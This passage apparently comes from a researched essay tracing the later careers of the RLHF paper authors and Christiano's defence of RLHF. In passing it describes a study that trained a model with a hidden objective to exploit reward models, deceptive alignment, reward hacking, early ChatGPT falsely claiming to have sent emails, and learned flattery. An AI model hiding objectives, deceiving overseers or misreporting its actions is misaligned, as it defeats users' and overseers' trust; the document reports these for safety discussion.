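Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and led its Scalable Alignment Team. The team worked on the safety of both language models and more general future systems, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He continued to work with human feedback there, and one of the team's projects was Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's judgements to answer factual questions and avoid saying harmful things.

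He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that when the team also trained Sparrow to write poetry, it readily wrote a racist poem on request, even though it was already fairly good at keeping racism out of its factual answers. The behavior it had learned from human raters on factual questions did not carry over to poems.

Irving says he and Amodei had already argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. They disagreed about whether a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well once it became much more capable. Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic, thought it would. Irving, who later went into government, expected a sharp change somewhere above human ability, where nobody has data. Sparrow is weak evidence for Irving's view because it was much less capable than today's models. When the interviewer raised this, Irving conceded that better models may well generalize better,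 but said developers were relying on that too heavily.

Irving joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. That October, he gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to know enough to coordinate on reducing the risk. He also thought he could achieve more there than on a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers worked on the technical side of policy. All but one of the people he asked for advice agreed.

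He also gave a more personal reason. He wrote that safety research inside an AI company both improves safety and speeds up AI progress generally. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the harm were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day", and it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall. His unease matters to the dispute about RLHF because he helped create the method, though he was writing about company safety work in general rather than RLHF in particular.

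At AISI he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. In June 2026 he left to start a non-profit with researchers from AISI and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The non-profit launched as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and is now called Resolution.

Resolution is looking for theoretical reasons to expect that an AI system will stay aligned in situations that nobody can test in advance. Its founders gave two reasons for working outside the existing AI companies. They thought that safety research in the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental. They also said that if they found only evidence that alignment is hard, they might "need to yell", which is easier from outside.

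The launch post cites Irving's early role in RLHF as a reason for strong theorists to join him, so his reputation from that work has helped him build an organization devoted to what human feedback cannot do. Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. The founders admitted that this could hurt newcomers, since Resolution will compete with smaller groups for experienced researchers who might otherwise have trained them. Irving once ran the OpenAI team on which several of the founding authors learned the work.

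### Two newcomers and what they took with them

Daniel Ziegler studied formal verification (mathematically proving that software does what it should) at MIT, then dropped out of a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford. He told a podcast in 2018 that he got his job at OpenAI after spending about six weeks preparing for the interview. In 2019 he was the first author of the paper that applied RLHF to language models.

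Daniel Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI, working on RLHF and GPT-3, and two at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory, according to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*. He was leading Redwood's adversarial training team in August 2022, when Filan (2022) interviewed him for *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team was trying to build a filter that would almost never let through a passage of fiction in which someone gets hurt. It paid contractors to find passages that fooled the filter, added these to the filter's training data and had the contractors search again. After several rounds, the contractors took about twice as long to find a passage that fooled it.

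Like the 2019 project, Redwood's used paid contractors, trained a network on their judgements, and had to keep the cost of labelling down. But Redwood's contractors had a different task, which was to find the model's weak points. Some contractors in 2019 had taken the shortcut of looking for copied sentences, whereas at Redwood it was useful for a contractor to discover a shortcut.

Ziegler then led METR's research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. He has since left METR, and his current employer is not known. His dblp bibliography, *Daniel M. Ziegler*, still lists his affiliation as Redwood, which he left for METR, and includes papers up to November 2025. In one of them, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), he returned to reward models. The researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, then tested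 whether other teams could discover its hidden objective. dblp lists Leike among the co-authors. Working with Anthropic's researchers doesn't prove that Ziegler was employed there, but he was clearly still doing safety research in 2025.

Hilton also came from a field far from AI safety, with a doctorate in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, he worked at OpenAI on RLHF, scaling laws (how a model's performance changes with its size and training) and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He, Schulman and Leo Gao measured how far a model can be trained against a reward model before its real quality falls, following up on the over-trained summaries of 2020. In 2023 he left for ARC, where he became executive director. When Christiano returned to that job, Hilton stayed as vice-president of research.

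As his career shows, someone who learns on a commercially useful project doesn't always stay in commercial work. The InstructGPT paper was his first founding paper and he worked on ChatGPT, so he saw the method at its most commercial. He then joined a small theoretical institute funded by donations. Ziegler also chose non-profits when he left OpenAI. Two people can't show what usually happens, and both had chosen to join a team that described its work as alignment. But their careers do show that practical experience with reward models and contractors was useful to safety researchers outside the companies.

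### The 2024 letter and the 2025 court brief

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI generally had to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Hilton wrote that month that he had signed such an agreement when he left, solely to keep his shares, and that it had also barred him from saying it existed. After the press reported these terms, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce them.

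Two weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The seven who gave their names included three founding authors of RLHF: Hilton, Wainwright and Ziegler. They argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to share it and have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Ordinary protection for whistleblowers would not be enough, they wrote, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to commit to four things:

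1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding earned pay or shares.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. To let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

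The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, since it would leave employees to decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories tried to limit it by agreeing that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined two years later.

The second document was a legal brief about who should control OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm under the non-profit's control. By 2025 it was planning to restructure, and Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, was suing to stop it. In April of that year, twelve former employees asked the court to consider the brief. Hilton and Wainwright were among them again, this time with Jeffrey Wu, who had been on the Reflection team.

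The signatories argued that non-profit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that giving it up would violate that mission. They also said that OpenAI's leaders had used the structure to recruit people, assuring them that a non-profit with a duty to the public would have the final say. The signatories were useful witnesses on recruitment because OpenAI had recruited them, but they were less well placed to say what a court should do about it.

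OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed a restructuring on that basis in October. The brief may have helped, but the OpenAI Foundation credits year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In 2026 Christiano joined the board whose authority his former colleagues had tried to protect.

Neither document mentions RLHF as a problem. The four founding authors who signed one or both were asking who could check OpenAI's decisions, not whether their own research had done harm. All four had done human-feedback research at OpenAI, but this had not made them reliable defenders of the company.

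### The authors who are harder to trace

Wu stayed at OpenAI longer than most of the Reflection team. He was first author of the company's paper on summarizing whole books and later worked under Leike on weak-to-strong generalization. He had left by the time of the court brief, and his current job is not known.

Stiennon, the first author of the 2020 summarization paper, also worked on the book project. He must have left OpenAI by August 2022, when Hilton counted four of the seven Reflection members still there. Those four were Ouyang, Lowe and Voss, whom ChatGPT's credits place at OpenAI after that date, and Wu, whose later papers do the same. Christiano and Ziegler had already left. Stiennon's work since then is not known.

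Before he joined OpenAI, Wainwright worked on a different safety problem at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. He helped build SafeLife (2019), a set of simulated worlds for testing whether an agent can do its job without damaging its surroundings. Apart from the letter and the brief, his work since leaving OpenAI is not known.

Agarwal, Mishkin and Slama moved towards policy while staying close to OpenAI's products. All three co-wrote OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), which recommended, among other things, that agents ask for approval before important actions and that people always be able to shut them down. Earlier that year, Mishkin co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of how many American jobs language models might affect. Agarwal and Slama are in the ChatGPT credits, and Agarwal is also credited on the safety documentation for gpt-oss, two models that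 OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Her work has been about making released products safe, so it is hard to classify as either safety or commerce.

The two remaining authors, Legg and Martic, come from the DeepMind half of the original collaboration. Legg stayed at the company, which he co-founded. In April 2025, as its Chief AGI Scientist, he co-wrote its plan for making future general-purpose AI safe, which relies partly on AI systems helping people judge other AI systems. Martic worked with Leike and Legg on the 2018 agenda. His current post is not known.

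## Authors who went on to product training, company leadership and investment

The other sixteen authors include most of the people who turned RLHF into a way of making products, but several are hard to place on either side of the dispute. Ryan Lowe, who led the production work at OpenAI, now argues that preferences are a poor way to represent what people care about. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, later left OpenAI for a competitor, saying he wanted to focus on alignment.

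### Long Ouyang and the step into post-training

Ouyang moved most directly from safety research into products, because he kept the same employer and method. He was one of Reflection's seven members, then first author of the InstructGPT paper, and then one of the people OpenAI credited with ChatGPT. On the summarization project, the team had learned how to manage contractors, fit a reward model and stop a language model from exploiting it. Post-training for a product required the same skills on a much wider range of tasks.

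Customers asked InstructGPT to answer questions, hold conversations, extract information and write from scratch, and some requests touched on controversial subjects. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues explained that they therefore used a screening test to find contractors who could recognize harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors they hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as researchers had in the summarization project. A second group, who took no test and supplied no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77%, so the test doesn't seem to have increased agreement.

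The rule for training the reward model also carried over. It was the 2017 formula applied to whole answers instead of clips, with an adjustment for rankings:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred in a pair, y₂ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The sum covers all N pairs in one contractor's ranking. Without the division by N, a prompt with nine ranked answers would count six times as much as one with four, because it supplies six times as many pairs.

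The standards for judging an answer changed more. Contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also recorded whether it attempted the right task, followed the user's explicit constraints, contained made-up information, or used language unsuitable for a customer assistant. Safety researchers and companies both want to know how often a model makes things up, but the check on language came from the needs of the product.

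Ouyang and colleagues also compared their data with FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions that academic researchers were using. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, these models did slightly worse than the model that had only imitated contractors' answers, and contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to both the FLAN and T0 models. The public datasets did not resemble what customers asked for. Someone who knew how to collect better data was therefore valuable to a company selling a language model, whatever their original reason for doing the work.

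Ouyang was still a research scientist at OpenAI in January 2023, when he and Lowe appeared on a machine-learning podcast, Deep Papers' *ChatGPT and InstructGPT* (2023). His career is good evidence that a safety project could train someone for product work, but his later posts are not known, so we can't tell whether he stayed in product work.

### Ryan Lowe's case against preferences

Lowe studied dialogue systems and multi-agent reinforcement learning as a graduate student at McGill University, and began working on alignment at OpenAI in November 2019, according to The Org's profile, *Ryan Lowe*. So he was interested in conversational AI well before RLHF made it a large business. The profile still lists him at OpenAI, but it is out of date. It is not known when or why he left.

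In July 2025 Lowe announced a research programme called Full-Stack Alignment on Bluesky, calling it the most ambitious project he had ever undertaken (ryantlowe.bsky.social, 2025). He now works with the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit that tries to align AI with human values. The workshop version of the programme's main paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Lowe, Edelman and colleagues, 2025), lists him as first author.

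The longer version starts from a limit of alignment as most developers understand it. An AI system may do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator's goals conflict with theirs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of a service that recommends posts. A user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the software measures engagement, the company tracks daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Little of what the user wanted remains after these steps. Lowe and his co-authors therefore want to align AI, companies, markets and governments with what people value, all at the same time.

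They think this is difficult partly because developers and economists usually represent what people care about as a ranking of options, with A above B and B above C. They count RLHF among the methods that do this and have two main objections.

One objection is that a preference mixes values with everything else that affects a choice, such as habit, addiction or pressure from other people. Someone may rank a career above relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ordering looks the same in both cases. The other objection is that an ordering contains no reasons. If one group wants more protection for free speech and another wants more moderation of harmful posts, each can explain why, and they may be able to reconcile some of their differences, but a record of their preferences includes only the disagreement.

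RLHF fits this description closely, because a reward model receives the contractor's choice but not the reason for it. With the 2019 summarizer, for example, some contractors probably chose copied sentences because they were easy to check, but the reward model could not distinguish that from a judgement that copying made a better summary. Better instructions and closer supervision arguably dealt with much of this problem in 2020, without any new theory of value. However, Edelman and colleagues argue in general terms that every attempt to clean up preferences relies on a judgement from outside the preferences about which ones should count. Telling contractors to mark down copying is one such judgement.

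As an alternative, they propose what they call thick models of value, structured descriptions of values and norms that include why people hold them. An assistant with such a model might find out that a user asking about health wants energy and enjoyment, not the longest possible life. It should also be able to tell a lasting value from a passing wish, and apply the reasons behind a value to a situation nobody has described. Such a model is much harder to build than a reward model, and Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists Lowe and estimates that the equivalent of about five full-time people work on this agenda.

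Lowe has moved from product work to alignment research. Edelman and colleagues list RLHF beside beneficial systems such as kidney exchanges and the allocation of school places, so their paper should not be read as an admission of wrongdoing. The InstructGPT team, which Lowe led with Leike, had already acknowledged part of the problem in 2022, when it wrote that its procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

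### John Schulman's three employers

Schulman co-founded OpenAI, so he was already senior when he worked on RLHF. After ChatGPT he led the company's post-training, and in 2024 he discussed that work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

He gave an example of how it could make a model more honest. Early versions of ChatGPT would sometimes claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. The team wrote about 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. The model then gave similar answers about many abilities it lacked, including ones the examples had not covered.

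This is the opposite of what Irving saw at DeepMind, where Sparrow's good behaviour on factual questions did not extend to poems. The two cases don't necessarily conflict, because admitting that you can't call a taxi is much like admitting that you can't send an email, while writing a racist poem is very different from answering a factual question. Still, someone in Schulman's position might understandably come to think that product work and alignment work were much the same, since the model's false claims about emails both annoyed customers and misled them.

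He did not think the similarity would hold for every system. He told Patel that RLHF felt very safe when a model was only trying to write a message that would please someone. But a model that took a long series of actions with software tools might have an incentive to do strange things along the way, and he thought developers would need to test such models carefully and watch them after release.

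When Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI gave Schulman more responsibility for safety. He was already leading alignment for products such as ChatGPT, and Futurism's *New (Old) Team* says the company promoted him to its lead safety position. The Decoder says only that he was set to take over Leike's role, so it is unclear how far the handover had gone. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quoted him as saying he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work.

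Schulman added that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving OpenAI, and that its leaders had been very committed to investing in it. That is hard to reconcile with Leike's account of a team struggling for computing power, which Fortune had reported three months earlier. Each may have been right about the part of the company he knew best, since Schulman had worked on the alignment of products and Leike on systems that people can't supervise. Two farewell posts are weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI took alignment.

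Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, he said that leaving was not easy because he liked the research environment and his colleagues, but that he had chosen another opportunity he found "extremely compelling", without explaining what made it so. He left for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Although he had joined Anthropic for a reason related to alignment, he did not give one for leaving.

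He was still at Thinking Machines in September 2026, when Patel (2026) introduced him as its chief scientist in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. In that discussion he said that AI had not yet made research explosively faster, partly because models still show worse judgement than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough. He was talking about productivity, but researchers working on scalable oversight face a similar difficulty.

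Thinking Machines, a commercial company with large investors, raised about $2 billion in mid-2025, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* (2026). In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, where both had worked on ChatGPT with Schulman. People with this experience can evidently move between companies easily, so it would be a mistake to treat each move as a judgment about safety.

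### Amanda Askell, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown at Anthropic

Askell did her part of the InstructGPT work at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic by the time the paper came out. The InstructGPT team took its definition of an aligned model from a 2021 Anthropic paper on which she was first author. Under that definition, a language model should be helpful (it helps users with their tasks), honest (it doesn't make things up or mislead them) and harmless (it doesn't hurt people or the environment). Customers will pay for helpfulness, so the definition of alignment that both companies used already included much of what makes a good product.

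The 2021 paper also proposed testing alignment methods on language assistants. Anthropic later sold such an assistant, Claude, and Askell works on its character, the values and manner that its training is meant to give it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave that the company uses in training, and named her as its main author. When Anthropic first described its character training in 2024, it said that it considered the work part of alignment, though people might see character as a product feature.

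Askell's work seems to serve both safety and commerce. A chatbot that is pleasant, candid and sensible is easier to sell, and its character also affects what it does when nobody has given it a rule. The two aims conflict when a user would rather hear something untrue. A reward model trained on users' choices may learn to favour flattery, because people often like it, while a model with an honest character should give the unwelcome answer. If Claude does so, Askell's work serves safety but makes the product somewhat less appealing, at least in the short run, whereas flattery puts the product first. We can't tell from her job title how often each happens.

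Edelman and colleagues also criticize this approach. They include Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training a model on written principles, among the approaches that put values into plain text without saying what a value is. They argue that such principles tend to be vague and that developers have to keep patching them when new situations reveal gaps. Lowe and Askell therefore disagree about how to describe values to an AI system, but they were co-authors in 2022, and both now work on alternatives to relying on contractors' choices alone.

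Amodei and Brown helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei is its chief executive. Brown had earlier returned to OpenAI from Google Brain and was first author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model to which reinforcement learning from human feedback was first applied commercially. Anthropic sells access to its models and also employs Leike's alignment researchers, so anyone running it is responsible for both commerce and safety. It is therefore more useful to ask what the company does when the two conflict than which one Amodei and Brown served, but their careers don't show this.

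### The rest of the sixteen

Alec Radford was best known at OpenAI for the GPT models. He helped Christiano get a language prototype running in the early work on RLHF, and he co-wrote two of the founding papers. He left at the end of 2024 to do independent research. His main work has been capabilities research throughout.

Fraser Kelton and Peter Welinder both worked on OpenAI's products, Kelton as head of product and Welinder as a vice-president. Kelton joined Spark Capital, a venture-capital firm, in 2023, and is the only one of the 29 known to have gone into investment. Both men were already in business when they co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, rather than safety researchers whom RLHF had drawn into it. Their authorship is a sign of how close the research had come to the product by 2022.

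Chelsea Voss, from Reflection, and Diogo Almeida appear in ChatGPT's credits, so they were working on it in late 2022. The InstructGPT paper lists twenty authors and marks nine as primary, including Almeida and Xu Jiang. Chong Zhang, Alex Ray, Luke Miller and Maddie Simens are among the other eleven. The later careers of all seven are not known.

### All 29 authors

The table classifies each author by their first known work after their last founding paper. "Both" means the author combined safety or policy research with product work or running a company. "Not known" means the table lacks this information, though the person may still work in AI or have a public record.

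| Author | First destination | Latest known post, with date |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Safety: ARC | Executive director of ARC, OpenAI Foundation board member, part-time US government adviser (November 2026) |
| Jan Leike | Both: alignment research and ChatGPT at OpenAI | Leads Alignment Science at Anthropic (March 2026) |
| Tom Brown | Capabilities: GPT-3 at OpenAI | Co-founder of Anthropic (2021) |
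| Miljan Martic | Safety: DeepMind | Not known; at DeepMind in 2018 |
| Shane Legg | Both: safety research and leadership at DeepMind | Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind (April 2025) |
| Dario Amodei | Both: Anthropic | Chief executive of Anthropic (2026) |
| Daniel Ziegler | Safety: Redwood Research | Not known; has left METR |
| Nisan Stiennon | Safety: book summaries at OpenAI | Not known; had left OpenAI by August 2022 |
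| Jeffrey Wu | Safety: weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI | Not known; had left OpenAI by April 2025 |
| Alec Radford | Capabilities: OpenAI | Independent research (end of 2024) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety: DeepMind | Co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution (June 2026) |
| Long Ouyang | Product: ChatGPT | Not known; at OpenAI in January 2023 |
| Ryan Lowe | Product: ChatGPT | Meaning Alignment Institute (December 2025) |
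| Chelsea Voss | Product: ChatGPT | Not known; at OpenAI in November 2022 |
| Xu Jiang | Not known | Not known; at OpenAI in 2022 |
| Diogo Almeida | Product: ChatGPT | Not known; at OpenAI in November 2022 |
| Carroll Wainwright | Product: ChatGPT | Not known; had left OpenAI by June 2024 |
| Pamela Mishkin | Policy: OpenAI | Not known; at OpenAI in December 2023 |
| Chong Zhang | Not known | Not known; at OpenAI in 2022 |
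| Sandhini Agarwal | Both: ChatGPT and policy research at OpenAI | Not known for 2026; at OpenAI in August 2025 |
| Katarina Slama | Both: ChatGPT and policy research at OpenAI | Not known; at OpenAI in December 2023 |
| Alex Ray | Not known | Not known; at OpenAI in 2022 |
| John Schulman | Both: ChatGPT and research on reward models at OpenAI | Chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2026) |
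| Jacob Hilton | Both: ChatGPT and research on reward models at OpenAI | Vice-president of research at ARC (2026) |
| Fraser Kelton | Investment: Spark Capital | Spark Capital (2023) |
| Luke Miller | Not known | Not known; at OpenAI in 2022 |
| Maddie Simens | Not known | Not known; at OpenAI in 2022 |
| Amanda Askell | Both: Anthropic | Works on Claude's character at Anthropic (January 2026) |
| Peter Welinder | Product: OpenAI | Not known; at OpenAI in 2022 |

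Six authors went first to safety research, six to products and eight to some combination. Two went to capabilities research, one to policy and one to investment. The first destinations of the other five are unknown, and if they all went to safety or all went to products, that field would lead the other by eleven to six.

A smaller count has had more attention in the AI safety field. In August 2022, Hilton wanted to correct a belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He counted the seven people who were in Reflection at the end of 2020 and found four still at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. The count was accurate, but it is easy to read too much into it, because it did not include Amodei, Brown and Askell, who all went to Anthropic. It also left out interpretability, and OpenAI stopped most of that work after Chris Olah, who had led it, co-founded Anthropic.

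Others in the field objected that many of those who left had cared about safety while working in other jobs, including engineering. Hilton then added a note that his count was not meant as a complete picture of the split, and he later regretted raising the subject. The count is also out of date. Of the four who were still at OpenAI, Lowe and Wu have since left, and the current jobs of Ouyang and Voss are unknown.

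### Why careers are weak evidence

These 29 people came to RLHF for different reasons. Christiano and Leike joined the project because they already worked on alignment, and they have worked on it ever since. Kelton and Welinder came from the product side. Their careers then diverged much as one would have predicted, so the experience of working on RLHF may explain little of the difference. Hilton's impression in 2022 was that most people at OpenAI had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, though this motive was more common among those who took safety jobs.

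Several of the best-known authors were also senior before they began this work. Legg had co-founded DeepMind and Schulman had co-founded OpenAI. They would probably have held important jobs in AI companies even if RLHF had never worked, and the same may be true of Amodei. The work is most likely to have changed the careers of less senior people, such as Ziegler, Ouyang and Voss, but for two of those three there is no record after early 2023.

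The gaps are unlikely to be random either. People who run organizations, sign open letters or appear on podcasts leave a public record, while an engineer who has spent four years improving a chatbot may leave almost none. The table therefore probably overstates how many authors became leaders or critics and understates how many are working on products.

Job titles also make it hard to separate safety work from commercial work. Schulman and Leike both worked on alignment at OpenAI, but Schulman's work included making ChatGPT behave better for customers, while Leike's included research on systems that did not yet exist. Irving and Schulman have both been chief scientists, Irving at a non-profit that seeks mathematical grounds for trusting AI and Schulman at a start-up with $2 billion from investors. Sorting people properly would require knowing what they worked on from week to week, which employers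 seldom publish.

Even a complete table would lack a comparison group. Hilton estimated that in 2022 OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. To find out how RLHF affected its researchers' careers, one would also want to follow colleagues who worked on something else, ideally people with similar interests who joined in the same years. ChatGPT made almost everyone with experience of language models more valuable to companies after 2022. If researchers who never worked on human feedback moved into product work at the same rate, RLHF may have changed the job market for both groups, with little additional effect on the people who invented it.

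## How the researchers themselves defend the work

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano published the fullest known defence of RLHF by any of the 29 authors. Some people in the safety field were blaming the method at the time for a new race between AI companies. Christiano wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, and he answered critics in the discussion that followed.

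### Christiano's argument

The defence starts from a view of alignment he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible approach was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train the system to act in ways that scored well. He didn't expect the plain version to be enough, because consequences can be hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could take over too quickly for anyone to correct it. But he thought it was very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. He expected that most people who disagreed with him about RLHF would turn out to disagree with him about that question.

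From there, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers need working solutions to basic problems before they can make much progress on harder ones.
2. More ambitious schemes such as debate use the same parts as RLHF, especially a reward learned from expensive human judgement.
3. Building a method teaches people how to turn alignment ideas into working systems, which will help even if later methods look very different.
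4. Someone would have developed RLHF anyway, so the founding authors mainly changed when it arrived and what form it took.

Christiano argued that basic solutions were needed because a warning sounds weak when nobody can test it. A researcher in 2016 could have said that RLHF would fix a model's ordinary faults but fail in some more exotic way. Few people would have cared, because nobody had built RLHF for complex tasks or seen the exotic failure, and existing systems had plenty of ordinary faults. He also thought that RLHF would solve many of the problems older alignment research addressed, so that research was necessary only if human feedback proved too expensive. The 2017 experiments had shown that human feedback was not too expensive for some tasks.

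Christiano had made a related point in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour that Alfour's AI safety company, Conjecture, later published. Alfour doubted that researchers could get good feedback on whether their alignment work was succeeding. Christiano replied that they could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous, and measure whether they were reducing it. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. If it does arise, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in advance too. These experiments need a model trained to earn a reward, and RLHF is one way to train one.

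Christiano's premise about practical experience came out of his long disagreement with Yudkowsky, who often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought some of those plans were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers get complicated systems working by taking small steps. He worried that if safety researchers avoided any problem whose solution might make AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all and then be unable to build a safety method when one was needed.

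### His replies to the objections

The most common complaint was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up its development. Christiano answered that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He credited ChatGPT's success more to its conversational format, easy public access and how little people knew about recent progress. He compared holding back RLHF to slow AI down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would resent taxes more. He also thought a delay would be partly undone, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly.

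The InstructGPT experiments don't show whether imitation would have done nearly as well, because the models trained with reinforcement learning also benefited from many thousands of extra human rankings. His reply might therefore be right about the algorithm but still understate the commercial value of the whole effort, including the contractors, the rankings and a team that knew how to use them.

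Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad but can miss harmful behaviour that looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have weak raters supervise a model and then bring in stronger ones to check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures he most wanted to study, in which a model misleads or overpowers the people supervising it. He also doubted that leaving superficial faults in place would force companies to look for deeper solutions. He thought they would try many other quick fixes or adopt RLHF later.

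That last point is convincing as a prediction about companies. However, a month earlier he had told Alfour that RLHF could hide the most important problem. If developers use human raters to reduce the risk of a takeover, their models may behave well until they are beyond human level and only then fail. Laboratory studies with deliberately weak raters might reveal the problem sooner, as Christiano hoped, but somebody has to run them, and developers have to believe that the results apply to their own models.

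Some critics argued that RLHF is less safe than imitation. A model that imitates people, or continues a carefully chosen prompt, mostly produces what a person might have written, whereas RLHF pushes it towards whatever scores well. Christiano thought this objection was "probably false" for models of equal usefulness, but he called the question complicated and said he was uncertain. He accepted that a model trained with RLHF would probably try to get high ratings by any means, including harming its raters' judgement. But he thought the alternatives also became dangerous when people tried to get more out of them. For example, he thought asking a text-predicting model which action would bring about a certain result was much less safe than training it on demonstrations from a laboratory. If RLHF did have dangers of its own, he would rather understand them than hope that no company ever thought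 of the method.

The objection that would do the most damage is that the whole approach cannot work. In that case RLHF is a first step towards nothing, and research on it makes a hopeless plan look respectable. Christiano agreed that this would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF" if it were true, because most of the benefits he claimed would not be real. He named three places where he found the case for it weak:

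- Nearly all the arguments that the approach fails apply to systems above human level, and nobody knows how far above.
- Whether deceptive alignment will appear despite simple countermeasures is an open question for experiments. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible but could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.
- Researchers may be able to improve RLHF in fundamental ways.

These are reasons to keep trying, which are much weaker than reasons to expect success. Christiano needs only the weaker claim, since a first step can be worth taking with even odds of success, but the size of the benefit then depends on a question that was still open when he wrote.

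### What he conceded

Christiano did not think that improving or studying RLHF was automatically alignment research, or necessarily good on balance. He wanted researchers to show how their work would help with an important failure. The work he was keenest on included:

- preventing failures in situations that developers cannot include in training
- getting correct answers to questions that raters can't easily judge
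- fixing cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't telling people
- creating small examples in the laboratory of the failures he feared most

Fixing a chatbot's obviously false statements could also count, if they were clearly alignment failures, but the list does not include making its answers more popular with contractors.

He also said the most compelling argument against the work's value was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. Most of the research that followed RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He said his big miscalculation was expecting debate, and schemes that break a task into smaller pieces, to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. They needed models roughly a hundred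 times larger.

He thought the main argument that he and his colleagues had done harm concerned the involvement of people motivated by safety in training language models, rather than RLHF itself. He still disagreed with the critics who made this argument, but found the disagreement more interesting.

Amodei's recollections make it harder to separate RLHF from the scaling of language models. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company released, he said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Similarly, he told a reporter in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. If so, the plan to use larger language models for human feedback is partly responsible for their development, and a defence of RLHF that sets those models aside leaves out one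 of its downsides.

"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Another co-founder said Amodei's safety team also worked on scaling because forecasting AI progress would help people take the team and safety seriously. Radford had his own interest in making language models more capable. Amodei defended the work, describing safety and scaling as intertwined, and said Anthropic's founders still believed this.

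### Was ChatGPT worth it?

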